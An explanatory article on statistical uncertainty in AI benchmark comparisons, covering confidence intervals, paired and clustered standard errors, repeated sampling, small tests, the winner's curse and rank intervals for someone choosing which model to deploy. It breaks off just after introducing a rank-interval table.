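# Uncertainty in AI model comparisons and the choice of which system to deploy

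## What a benchmark ranking tells someone choosing a model

Many organisations choosing an AI model start from a table of test scores. A hospital that needs software to summarise patient notes, or an engineering department that needs a coding assistant, can look up how dozens of models ranked on the same test. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a survey of 100 chief information officers in which outside benchmark scores had become a routine input to the choice of model. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, also counts procurement among the decisions that benchmark reports can inform. Many benchmark tables show one score per model. How much a gap between two scores should matter to a buyer depends on how much the scores would change if someone ran the test again, or ran it slightly differently.

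### The parts of a ranking

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a rule for scoring a model's answers. An item might be a multiple-choice chemistry question or a bug report that the model must resolve by changing the code. SWE-bench Verified, for years the standard coding benchmark, has 500 tasks from open-source projects. A model passes a task when its code change passes that task's tests. A leaderboard is a published table that ranks models by benchmark score or by the votes of people who compare their answers.

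A model is a trained network that turns an input into an output. It cannot open a file or look up last week's conversation unless other software lets it. That software, which supplies prompts, tools and memory, is called the harness (many engineers say "scaffold"). An organisation deploys a system, which consists of a model, its harness and its settings.

Leaderboards often blur the difference between a model and the agent built on it. An agent is a system that uses tools to work through a task in many steps. Jarmak (2026) complains in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that developers commonly evaluate coding agents as models and then deploy them as systems. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that any test of an agent tests the model together with its harness, the software that lets it act as an agent. Some publishers therefore name both in their results. For example,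 Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench*, a results page for a benchmark of command-line tasks, lists scores for pairs of model and agent software because the software can change the result.

### Two models on 400 questions

Suppose a benchmark has 400 questions. Model A gets 336 right, or 84%, and model B gets 328 right, or 82%. A ranks above B on the leaderboard by a margin of eight questions.

Each percentage is a point estimate, a single number given for an unknown quantity. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes two such quantities, accuracy on the exact questions in the benchmark and accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. A buyer nearly always cares about the wider population, since people at the hospital will ask different questions from the 400 in the benchmark. NIST notes that two models can differ significantly on the benchmark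 questions without differing significantly across the wider population.

To get from the set to the population, statisticians treat the items as a random sample. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) imagines a "question universe" from which the benchmark's authors happened to draw these questions and no others. The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the value it estimates, over repeated samples of that sort. For a share of right answers p on n items, the formula is

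SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

Each answer scores 1 or 0, so its variance is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that it is correct. Averaging n independent answers divides that variance by n, and the square root of the result is the standard error, in the same units as the score. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score.

| Model | Right out of 400 | Score | Standard error | 95% confidence interval |
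|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 336 | 84% | 1.83 points | 80.4% to 87.6% (±3.6) |
| B | 328 | 82% | 1.92 points | 78.2% to 85.8% (±3.8) |

The 95% describes the procedure that produces these ranges. If someone drew a fresh set of 400 questions a thousand times and calculated an interval each time, about 950 of the intervals would contain the model's true rate. People often misread this as a 95% chance that A's true rate lies between 80.4% and 87.6%, but under this definition the true rate is a fixed number, and this particular interval either contains it or misses it. Only about 83% of repeat scores on new questions, not 95%, would fall inside the range, because the original score and the repeat both vary with the questions drawn.

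The two intervals overlap for most of their length, but that alone does not show that the models are equal. Because both answered the same questions, comparing their results question by question can measure the gap more precisely. Readers also need to know what a chart's error bars represent, since some show one standard error and others a 95% interval. On the same data, A's bar could extend 1.8 points either way or 3.6. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* argues for the wider bar as the default.

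The formula is reliable only when two conditions hold, and the first is that the benchmark has enough items. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) accept this kind of interval for benchmarks with thousands of items but show that it estimates uncertainty poorly on those with fewer than a few hundred. The running example is just about large enough. Wilson's interval, a standard alternative that is more accurate in small samples, gives 80.1% to 87.3% for A, close to the formula's result.

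The other condition is independence, which benchmarks violate more often. If several questions ask about the same passage of text, a model that misunderstands the passage will tend to miss them all, so 400 such questions carry less information than 400 independent ones. Anthropic found that on popular benchmarks, standard errors that account for these clusters can be over three times as large as the simple ones. Tripling the standard error would widen A's interval to roughly 73% to 95%.

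### Where the uncertainty comes from

The formula most directly addresses the uncertainty that comes from which questions were sampled. If A succeeds on tax law questions 40 percentage points more often than B, twenty extra questions on tax law are enough to produce A's entire eight-question lead. An equally good benchmark might have left those questions out.

Run-to-run variation is the change in a system's score when someone repeats the same test with the same set-up. Models usually pick their words partly at random, so they can answer the same question correctly in one run and wrongly in the next. Jarmak gives a small example from a self-built testing tool. One configuration led another by 5.4 points on a family of five tasks because of a single unlucky run on one task, and the lead shrank to 0.35 points after three runs of each.

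How much a model's score changes between runs varies a lot from test to test. *Jais 3* (2026), a paper on an Arabic-centred model, reports results from running each benchmark three times. Almost 90% of results moved by less than a point, but on one benchmark of 100 questions the standard deviation reached 4.2 points. Agents take more steps, so their runs have more chances to diverge. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts on SWE-bench Verified and found that a single-run score could move by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. Outputs still vary when the randomness setting, called temperature, is zero, for reasons such as how the provider batches requests, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from NAAIMES, an international network of government AI bodies.

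Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the variation from the choice of questions "data noise" and the variation in a model's answers to the same question "prediction noise". The two variances add up to the total. With one attempt per question, the simple formula already includes both. Suppose A always solves three quarters of the questions and solves each of the others 36% of the time, so its average is still 84%. Asking every question a hundred times would narrow A's interval from ±3.6 points to about ±2.7. Narrowing it much further would require more questions, because the remaining spread comes from the choice of questions.

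The formula does not include the effects of the prompt or the harness. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, a leaderboard for a later version of the command-line benchmark, lists the model Gemini 3 Pro twice, at 73.9% in a harness called Terminus 2 and at 65.8% in Google's own Gemini CLI. The same model's scores differ by eight points, four times the gap between A and B. Prompt wording also affects scores, but published intervals rarely include it. The intervals in *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cover only the sampling of items.

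The computing resources available during a test can also change the result. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that one Claude model, run with the same harness and tasks, scored 6 points higher with no resource limits than under the strictest ones. Under strict limits, the software stopped a task as soon as it exceeded its memory allowance, even for a moment. On one statistics task, some models start by installing a large set of standard packages and run out of memory before they write any code, while others do the mathematics from scratch and finish. A memory limit can therefore favor one model over another.

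A benchmark ranking also depends on the grader, which is the program, person or, increasingly, language model that decides whether an answer is right. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reworded the instructions given to two grading models without changing their meaning. One grader changed its preferred answer on two of ten questions, and the other on three. The test was tiny, and both graders were older models. A larger study, *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), found a milder effect, in which small changes of wording can move a grader's agreement with the reference labels by 1 to 5 points.

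Some benchmark tasks are faulty. A correct fix can fail one SWE-bench Verified task because the hidden tests look for a function named "get_annotation", a name the task description never mentions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) audited 138 tasks that an earlier model had often failed and found material faults in 59.4% of them. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a successor, then withdrew the recommendation when its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* found that about 30% of the tasks in that benchmark were broken too.

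Finally, benchmark tasks differ from the work a model does once deployed. Ganhotra imagines an engineering director who reads "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a sales presentation, concludes that the model can handle incoming bug reports, and reorganises a team around it. The score might be accurate and still be a poor guide to how the model will handle that team's bugs, its code and the way it describes problems. NAAIMES advises evaluators to make the prompts, style of interaction and task difficulty resemble real use as far as practical.

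### Random error and bias

These sources fall into two groups that need different remedies. Random error raises a score on one occasion and lowers it on another, and it shrinks slowly as data accumulate. Because n is under a square root, quadrupling the number of questions only halves the interval. A's ±3.6 points would become ±1.8 with 1,600 questions and ±0.7 with 10,000.

Bias shifts a score in the same direction every time, so more data don't remove it. Suppose A's true rate is 84% and B's is 82%, but the grader rejects one in twenty of A's right answers because of how A formats them. A will then score 79.8% on average. With 10,000 questions, both intervals extend less than a point either side and no longer overlap, so B appears clearly better even though A is more accurate.

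Exposure to the test during training can also inflate a model's score, and repeating the run won't correct it. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for some SWE-bench Verified tasks. Seryakov raises the same concern from particle physics in *The Missing Error Bars in AI Research That Nobody Talks About*, arguing that researchers have to look for hidden biases in the design of an experiment and that no universal method will find them.

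Whether a source of error produces bias or random error depends partly on the tester. Using a single prompt throughout biases the scores in a constant way. If the tester instead draws prompts at random from many reasonable wordings, the prompt's effect becomes random error, which can be measured and reduced by averaging. A tester could in principle vary the computing set-up in the same way, but a buyer looking at a finished leaderboard cannot, and Anthropic warns that the uncertainty from set-ups comes on top of the usual confidence interval. Other biases have to be removed by fixing the benchmark itself. For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench reset the computing resources for every task and fixed 19 tasks.

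A bias can change a ranking only if it affects the models unequally. A broken question that no model can pass lowers the scores of A and B equally, so their order stays the same. A harness that suits A, or a leaked answer that only B has seen, can reverse the order, and the buyer couldn't tell from the ±3.6 and ±3.8 margins.

### Four views of what to do

People who accept all of this still disagree about what the buyer should do with 84% and 82%. Some hold, as *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* does, that evaluators should report intervals and that nobody should rely on a ranking without them. Others trust the ranking because they think the order of models is stable enough to choose by even when the scores vary. Decision theorists tend to reply that someone who must pick one system should pick the one with the higher expected benefit, however wide the interval. Some practitioners hold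 that only testing the models where they will be used can settle the choice.

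## Why report intervals when comparing two models

A buyer who picks model A because it scored 84% and model B scored 82% is relying on the gap between the scores, which is itself uncertain. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) made the first full case for calculating and publishing that uncertainty when comparing language models. Miller, who works at Anthropic, treats a benchmark as an experiment. Researchers in other sciences who measured two treatments would ask whether chance could explain the difference, but AI developers usually print the highest score in bold without addressing that question.

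Miller's example has two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought, competing for a job that involves coding and mathematics.

| Benchmark | Galleon | Dreadnought | Gap | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 65.5% | 63.0% | +2.5 | +1.2 to +3.8 |
| HumanEval (Python coding) | 83.6% | 86.7% | −3.1 | −7.2 to +1.0 |
| MGSM (school mathematics in several languages) | 75.3% | 78.0% | −2.7 | −6.1 to +0.7 |

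Dreadnought scores higher on two of the three benchmarks, and both leads are wider than Galleon's lead on MATH. But only the MATH interval excludes zero, which is the usual test for calling a gap statistically significant. MATH has 5,000 questions and HumanEval has 164. MGSM's 2,500 questions are 250 problems, each in ten languages. Miller concludes that a careful reader would tend to prefer Galleon. That goes a little far, since the HumanEval interval, from −7.2 to +1.0, lies mostly on Dreadnought's side of zero, and a buyer who mostly wants Python code might care more about HumanEval than about MATH. Still, the scores without intervals would not have shown how weak the evidence was for Dreadnought's two leads.

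### The interval on a gap

If two developers publish their scores separately, a reader can only combine the two standard errors:

SE(A − B) = √( SE_A² + SE_B² )

For the running example this is √(1.83² + 1.92²) = 2.65 points. The 95% interval extends 5.2 points either side of the 2.0-point gap, from −3.2 to +7.2. This is the right calculation when the models answered different questions. A and B answered the same 400, and their results line up like this:

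| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 308 | 28 |
| A wrong | 20 | 44 |

The models did equally well on 352 questions, which contribute nothing to the gap. The whole gap comes from the other 48, where A alone was right on 28 and B alone on 20. A paired comparison uses the difference on each question, d, which is +1 for the 28, −1 for the 20 and 0 for the rest. The mean of d is 8/400, or 2.0 points, and its variance and standard error are

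Var(d) = (28 + 20)/400 − (8/400)² = 0.1196

SE = √( 0.1196 / 400 ) = 1.73 points

The interval now runs from −1.4 to +5.4 points. It still includes zero, but it is a third narrower than the unpaired interval.

Pairing helps because A and B tend to miss many of the same questions. The variance of the paired difference equals Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B), and the covariance is larger when the models get more of the same questions right and wrong. If a test happens to include unusually many hard questions, both scores fall and the gap between them changes little. Pairing requires no further testing, only a record of which questions each model got right.

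The sign test gives a rough check. If the models were equally good, each of the 48 disputed questions would be as likely to go to A as to B, like the toss of a fair coin. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 28 to 20 would then be about 31%, which is the p-value. Wang shows that the sign test agrees closely with the paired formula when there are plenty of disputed questions.

A common shortcut is to check whether the two models' separate intervals overlap. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) recommends declaring no winner when they do. This rule is cautious and easy to apply, but it wastes information when results for each question are available. A's and B's intervals would overlap until the gap reached 7.4 points, while the paired test needs a gap of only about 3.4. The paper's intervals also cover only the variation in repeated answers to a fixed set of questions,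 not the variation from which questions were chosen for the benchmark.

Buyers often can't get the item results. Wang offers them a rule of thumb from a study of more than 100,000 pairs of models: the paired standard error of the gap is usually close to the ordinary standard error of one model's score. In the running example, this gives 1.83 points instead of 1.73, which is close enough. The rule fails when models score close to random guessing on a multiple-choice test, because their correct answers are then largely unrelated.

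*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a software library that takes a table of item results and returns a one-line comparison with the gap, its interval, the p-value and the number of questions. In that style, the running example would read "A leads B by 2.0 points, 95% interval −1.4 to +5.4, p = 0.31, n = 400." The interval means that A could plausibly be anywhere from about one point worse than B to about five points better.

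### How many questions a comparison needs

An interval that includes zero can mean that the models are about equal, or that the test was too small to separate them. Miller therefore wants testers to do the arithmetic before they start. They choose the smallest gap worth detecting, δ, and accept two risks. One is the risk of announcing a gap that isn't there, usually 5%. The other is the risk of missing a real gap of size δ, usually 20%, which statisticians describe as 80% power. With one answer per question, the number of questions is

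n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × Var(d) / δ²

Here 1.96 and 0.84 are the numbers of standard errors that correspond to the two risks. For a true gap of 2 points and the variance of 0.1196 from the running example, n is about 2,350, nearly six times the 400 questions available. Halving the gap quadruples n, so detecting a 1-point gap would take about 9,400 questions. In Miller's own example, detecting a 3-point gap under assumed variances takes 969 questions, and Miller suggests on that basis that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000.

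The formula can also be used to find the smallest gap that a test of a given size can reliably detect. With 400 questions, the smallest gap that A and B's tester could detect with 80% power is 4.8 points. If the true gap is 2 points, the test has only about a 21% chance of detecting it. An observed gap must reach 3.4 points to be significant, so any significant result in A's favour would overstate that 2-point gap by at least 70%.

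Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, turns this into a number that a leaderboard could print beside each gap. The resolution ratio is

q = N / N*

where N is the number of questions in the benchmark and N* is the number needed to detect a gap of the observed size with 80% power. The running example has q = 400/2,350, or 0.17. Kotawala calls a gap resolved when q is at least 1, which happens when the gap is at least 2.8 standard errors. That is stricter than ordinary significance, which needs only 1.96. On the HellaSwag benchmark, for instance, two older open models were 0.46 points apart over 10,042 questions. One standard test gave p = 0.049, just inside the usual threshold, but q was only about a half.

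A low q does not show that two models are equal, as Kotawala points out. For a single pair, q adds no information to the p-value, but it expresses the shortfall in terms of questions, which is easier to act on. A weakness of N* is that it depends on the observed gap, which is uncertain. If the true gap between A and B were 3 points, about 1,040 questions would be enough. A buyer planning a test is better off calculating N* from the smallest gap that would matter to the organisation.

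Kotawala applied the ratio to 40 comparisons among five open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on four benchmarks. Eleven comparisons were unresolved, including all seven with gaps of 2 points or less, while every gap above 5 points was resolved. On one leaderboard for MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge test of 12,032 questions, four of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten were unresolved. These models are old, but the same calculation applies to newer models with equally close scores. Gaps are even harder to resolve when many models are compared at once.

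Planning for a paired test greatly reduces the number of questions needed. Across Kotawala's 40 comparisons, the paired formula required a median of 2.15 times fewer questions than the unpaired one. The saving is similar for A and B, which need 2,350 questions under the paired formula and about 5,530 under the unpaired one. Several popular calculators return the number of items per group for an unpaired study. Multiplying that number by one minus the correlation between the models gives only about half the questions needed, because it doesn't account for the variance that both models contribute. In Kotawala's worked case, it gives 515 questions when the right answer is 1,028.

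### Questions that come in groups

All these formulas assume independent questions. When a benchmark asks several questions about one passage, or makes many versions of one problem, Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which economists and other social scientists already use. For a paired comparison, with d̄ the mean difference and c running over the groups, the formula is

SE = (1/n) × √( Σ_c [ Σ_{i in c} (d_i − d̄) ]² )

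The tester adds up the deviations within each group before squaring. If the deviations in a group are unrelated, they largely cancel and the result is close to the simple standard error, but if they all have the same sign, the group's total is large and the standard error grows.

The increase in standard error varies widely. Anthropic reported the threefold increase on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages. Miller also found that the standard error nearly doubled on MGSM but rose by only a tenth on RACE-H, another reading test. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) reports increases of 1.4 to 2.1 times in simulations.

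Correlation between questions in the same group increases the variance by a factor that survey statisticians call the design effect. With m questions in each group and a correlation of ρ between them, the design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Suppose the 400 questions came from 40 passages, ten to a passage, and the differences between A and B had a correlation of 0.1 within passages. The design effect would be 1.9, and the margin of error on the gap would widen from 3.4 points to 4.7.

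Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested how badly the simple interval can fail. Qiu repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems from GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates many variants of each school mathematics problem from a template, and scored a small mathematics model on each set. The score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the 100 problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants each. The simple 95% interval was the same width in both cases, so with ten templates it contained the right value only 51% of the time.

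Clustered methods help less when there are few groups. Resampling whole templates, the usual computer-based version of the correction, raised coverage only from 51% to 85%, because ten templates are too few to estimate how much templates differ. Qiu instead estimated the correlation from separate earlier data and widened the simple interval accordingly, which brought coverage to between 93% and 98% for ordinary accuracy.

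The 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified come from only 12 code repositories, but for a typical system, differences between repositories account for about 3% of the variation in results. Forty tasks from two repositories still give about as much precision as 26 tasks chosen at random. Qiu also used the public results of ten earlier systems to predict the loss of precision for a typical new system to within 3%, for tests that drew on two or more repositories. A buyer planning a small coding test could do the same at no cost.

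Comparing two models takes more questions when one model's lead is clustered in a few areas. If both models do badly on the same passage, the effect cancels out. The fourth and fifth models on Kotawala's MMLU-Pro list were 6.6 points apart, a gap that 432 independent questions would be enough to detect. But most of the lead came from particular subjects, and treating the 14 subjects as groups raised the requirement to 13,621 questions, more than the whole benchmark contains.

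Whether to treat subjects as groups depends on what the buyer wants to know. Qiu found that a mathematics benchmark seemed severely clustered when grouped by subject and difficulty, but the clustering vanished once every sample had the same mix of subjects and difficulties. A buyer can reasonably use the simpler margin of error, which ignores grouping, if their work will cover the same subjects in the same proportions. If they expect unfamiliar subjects, they need the larger margin that accounts for grouping.

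### Asking each question more than once

A tester who can't get more questions can ask the same ones again. How much that helps depends on the balance between Wang's data noise and prediction noise. For the gap between two models, the law of total variance splits them as

Var(A − B) = Var_x( E_ε[A − B] ) + E_x( Var_ε[A − B] )

Here x is the question and ε is the randomness in the answers. The first term, data noise, measures how much the models' average gap varies from question to question. The second, prediction noise, measures how much the gap on a given question varies when the models answer it again. Averaging each model's results over K answers per question divides the second term by K and leaves the first unchanged.

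Miller calculated how much repeated sampling could reduce the variance of a model's score. If the model's chance of success were spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, asking each question twice would cut the variance by a third, and asking four times would halve it. No amount of repetition could cut it by more than two thirds. Wang measured both prediction noise (variation in a model's answers to the same question) and data noise (variation from the choice of questions) on real models, and found that prediction noise is usually larger in paired comparisons.

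Subtracting one model's score from the other's on each question cancels much of the data noise, because two models tend to get the same questions wrong. It doesn't cancel any prediction noise, because the models' random errors are unrelated. On MATH500, a benchmark of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half that from prediction noise.

If the ratio were exactly one half for both A and B, and the gap stayed at 2.0 points however often they answered, the margins would be as follows.

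| Answers per question | Margin for these 400 questions | Margin for the wider population of questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±3.0 | ±3.4 |
| 4 | ±1.5 | ±2.1 |
| 10 | ±1.0 | ±1.8 |
| No limit | 0 | ±1.5 |

With ten answers per question, the interval for the wider population would exclude zero. The tester would need about 660 questions, rather than 2,350, to detect a true 2-point gap with 80% power. This takes more computing, since each model must give 6,600 answers, but good questions are often harder to get than computing time.

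Wang's figures for HumanEval, which has 164 questions, show the benefit of combining pairing with averaging. The smallest gap that an unpaired comparison of single answers can establish is about 11 points. Pairing or averaging alone lowers that to 8, because each leaves the noise that the other reduces. Using both lowers it to between 2 and 4. Wang also compared two training runs on SWE-bench Verified. The difference was 1.7 standard errors with paired single answers and 3.5 after averaging over five successive versions of each model.

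Repeated runs are easy to misuse. If a tester runs the benchmark five times and reports the spread of the five scores, the interval reflects only prediction noise, so it will be too narrow for anyone who cares how the model would do on questions outside the benchmark. It is also wrong to treat 400 questions answered ten times each as 4,000 independent results, because answers to the same question are correlated.

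Miller advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, to get steadier answers. In one example, a model's chance of being right on a true-or-false test is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. At temperature zero, the model always gives its likelier answer, so it is always right on some questions and always wrong on the rest. This eliminates prediction noise but triples data noise, which averaging repeated answers can't reduce. Wang saw a similar shift on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Most of the noise was data noise at a temperature of 0.2 and prediction noise at 0.8, while the total hardly changed.

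The average is also not always the right thing to estimate. Wang imagines one model that always succeeds on half the questions and never on the others, and a second that succeeds one time in ten on every question. The first has the higher average, 50% against 10%, but if a program can check the answers and the user can keep trying, the second will eventually solve every question. Averaging can also make a trivial difference statistically significant if it is consistent enough, so the buyer still has to decide how large a difference matters.

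### Small tests

Many buyers write their own tests, which tend to be short. The intervals so far rely on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent results follows a bell-shaped normal curve. Bowyer and colleagues tested how well intervals work with few results. They drew 100 true accuracies evenly between 0 and 1, simulated 200 tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions for each, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy. Even with 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. Both this interval and the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed results, did worse on shorter tests.

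There are two causes. A normal curve is symmetrical and has no limits, while a model scoring near 100% has little room above its score and plenty below. The formula also calculates the standard error from the observed score, so a perfect score gives a standard error of zero.

Suppose the buyer of A and B writes 20 questions from its own work. A gets all 20 right and B gets 18.

| Method | A, 20 of 20 | B, 18 of 20 |
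|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 100% to 100% | 76.9% to 103.1% |
| Wilson | 83.9% to 100% | 69.9% to 97.2% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 83.2% to 100% | 68.3% to 98.8% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 83.9% to 99.9% | 69.6% to 97.0% |

The first row implies that A will never make a mistake and that B might be right more than 100% of the time. Wilson's method avoids both errors. Its interval contains every possible true rate θ that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, where the standard error is calculated from θ as √(θ(1 − θ)/n). For a perfect score, the lowest such rate is n/(n + 1.96²), or 20/23.84 when n = 20. The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead of the normal curve. It guarantees at least 95% coverage but is usually wider than necessary.

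The Bayesian method starts from a prior, a distribution that describes what the tester believes about a model's accuracy before seeing any results. Bowyer and colleagues use a uniform prior, which treats every accuracy as equally likely. After the test, the accuracy follows a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + the number of right answers and 1 + the number of wrong answers, and the middle 95% of that distribution is the interval. Unlike an ordinary confidence interval, this interval has a 95% chance of containing the true accuracy, given the prior.

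The same method gives the probability that one model is better than the other. For A and B on the 20 questions, it is about 88% if the two sets of answers are treated as unrelated. Bowyer and colleagues prefer a paired version when results for each question are available. This version draws thousands of combinations of two accuracies and a correlation, then weights each combination by how well it predicts the four counts in a table like the one for the 400 questions. In their simulations of paired comparisons, only the Bayesian methods stayed close to the stated coverage on small tests.

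Those simulations somewhat favour the Bayesian method, because the true accuracies came from the same uniform distribution that it assumes. Bowyer and colleagues checked this by drawing the accuracies from other distributions. The Bayesian intervals then tended to be too wide on very small tests, which is safer than being too narrow, and they improved quickly with more questions. Bowyer and colleagues also respond to the objection that the usual formula works well enough on large samples. They reply that it is hard to tell in advance how large is large enough, and that the alternatives are just as easy to run.

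Even at 100 questions, coverage falls only from 95% to 92.5%, compared with the 51% Qiu found when problems shared templates. A buyer with limited time should therefore check for related questions first.

### The fixed benchmark and the wider population

An interval is only meaningful once the tester has decided whether it describes accuracy on the exact benchmark questions or across the wider population of questions. NIST calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy. NIST's *New Report*, the agency's summary of its February 2026 publication AI 800-3, observes that evaluators often publish an average without deciding which they mean. The simple formula gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy, because it includes variation from sampling questions even when the questions are fixed.

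In the table of repeated answers, the conclusion can depend on the target. With four answers per question, the interval for the gap between A and B on the 400 test questions is 0.5 to 3.5 points, clearly above zero. For the wider population of questions, it is −0.1 to 4.1 points, which includes zero. Benchmark accuracy is the right target when the test includes every question that matters, as in Wang's example of a driving exam whose questions are all published.

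NIST's proposed tool is the generalized linear mixed model, which other sciences use routinely and AI evaluators rarely do. In its simplest form, it supposes that the chance p that model m answers question i correctly follows

log( p / (1 − p) ) = a_m + u_i

where a_m is the model's ability and u_i is how easy the question is. Each model's ability is a fixed number to estimate. The u_i are random draws from a bell curve whose width the method also estimates. Because every model's results help to locate every question's difficulty, the method extracts more from the same data than a separate average for each model.

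Mandujano Reyes's method extends Miller's approach more than it competes with it. Mandujano Reyes proves that for two models, a simpler linear version gives exactly the paired standard error, and that it also gives the clustered one if all questions within a group are equally correlated. The choice of terms matters, though. In Mandujano Reyes's first analysis of 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions, which included a term for each subject but none for individual questions, the standard error of a gap was 1.57 points. Adding the question term reduced it to 1.30, close to the 1.28 from a paired test.

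NIST tried the approach on 22 leading models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (multilingual knowledge questions). On GPQA-Diamond, the mixed model's accuracy estimates were similar to the plain averages, and its intervals for generalized accuracy were the narrowest of the methods compared. This extra precision depends on additional assumptions, such as how question difficulty is distributed. If those assumptions are wrong, the intervals may be too narrow. Testers can check some of them against the data, but Miller's paired formula remains the safer default for a buyer comparing two models without a statistician.

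Testers can also use the mixed model to decide what further testing would help. The tested models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables of data and one on whether arguments are logically valid. On the table problems, models answered a given question fairly consistently but did much better on some questions than on others. On the logic problems, results varied less between questions and more between attempts at the same question. To get a more precise score, a tester would write more questions for the first task and repeat the existing ones for the second.

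## Why report intervals when picking the best of many models

The comparison of A with B assumed that the buyer had chosen those two models in advance. Leaderboard users more often pick the top model from a list of dozens. That choice assumes the top model is the best, which takes more evidence to support than the claim that A beats B. Among ten models, A has to be better than all nine others, and the buyer singles out A only after seeing that it scored highest.

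More comparisons also mean more false positives. Ten models make 45 pairs. If all ten were equally good, testing every pair at the usual 5% level would show at least one significant difference about 60% of the time.

### Why the winner's score is usually too high

Suppose ten models all have a true rate of 84%, and each answers its own random set of 400 questions. Each score has a standard error of 1.83 points, so some models score above 84% and others below. The highest of ten draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.54 standard errors above the middle, which makes the winner's expected score

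84 + 1.54 × 1.83 = 86.8%

The winner's score overstates its ability by about 2.8 points, although none of the ten tests was biased. The bias comes from picking the highest score. Statisticians call it the winner's curse, a term from auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value. The bias grows with the number of models compared. With 100 equally good models, the winner's score would overstate its ability by 4.6 points on average.

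A buyer who picks the winner here loses nothing, since all ten models are equally good. But a buyer who treats 86.8% as the winner's true accuracy could misjudge whether any model is accurate enough to deploy, or whether the winner is worth a higher price.

Real leaderboards usually give every model the same questions, which reduces the bias for the same reason that pairing narrows the interval on a gap: only the part of the error that differs between models matters. If every pair of scores has a correlation of ρ, the expected excess is

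1.54 × SE × √(1 − ρ)

The results of A and B in the running example have a correlation of 0.58. If every pair of the ten models had that correlation, the excess would fall from 2.8 points to 1.8. It is smaller still when the models truly differ, because a clearly better model can win without luck.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the excess on real leaderboards by repeatedly drawing a smaller set of tasks at random from the benchmark and ranking the models again. For each draw, they recorded how far the new winner's score on the smaller set exceeded its score on the full benchmark. The correction is the average of these differences over thousands of draws, scaled to the size of the full benchmark.

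A February 2026 snapshot of SWE-bench Verified had 173 entries, with two systems tied for the lead at 79.2%. The estimated excess was 0.9 points, which is larger than seven of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025.

Across 14 benchmarks, the correction for the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. The largest correction was for an instruction-following test with only 50 tasks and 81 models. Halving the excess in the top score takes about four times as many tasks, as does halving the width of an interval.

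Xu and colleagues checked the method by splitting each benchmark in half, picking the winner on one half and scoring it again on the other. The two scores differed by an average of 2.4 points before the correction and 0.7 after it, though half-length tests make the problem about 1.4 times worse than on the full benchmark. They also simulated a leaderboard like SWE-bench Verified, where they knew every model's true rate. The correction cut the winner's average excess from 1.41 points to 0.21, but the typical error in the winner's score fell only from 1.97 points to 1.55. So a corrected score is close to right on average but can still be well off in a particular case.

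The split-half check also suggests a remedy for buyers who can run their own tests. They can use the leaderboard to draw up a shortlist and then score those models on new questions. Luck on the old questions doesn't affect the new scores. Picking the highest new score reintroduces some bias, but less than before, because fewer models are being compared.

### How to calculate a rank interval

Even with a corrected score, a buyer can't tell which other models might deserve first place. A rank interval gives the range of ranks a model could truly hold, given the evidence. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) builds one from paired comparisons in four steps.

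1. Test every pair of models in both directions, asking whether the first is better and whether it is worse.
2. For each model, correct its tests for the number of rivals.
3. Count the rivals that are significantly better. The model's best possible rank is one more than that number.
4. Count the rivals that are significantly worse. The model's worst possible rank is the total number of models minus that number.

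The correction in the second step is usually Holm's procedure. With nine rivals, the tester sorts the nine p-values from smallest to largest. The smallest must be below 0.025/9, the next below 0.025/8, and so on, and the tester stops at the first p-value that isn't below its threshold. The thresholds use 0.025 because the "better" tests and the "worse" tests each get half of the 5% risk.

Suppose A and B compete with eight more models, C to J, which score 81%, 80%, 79%, 78%, 76%, 74%, 72% and 70%. If every gap has the same paired standard error as the gap between A and B, 1.73 points, the top five models have these intervals:

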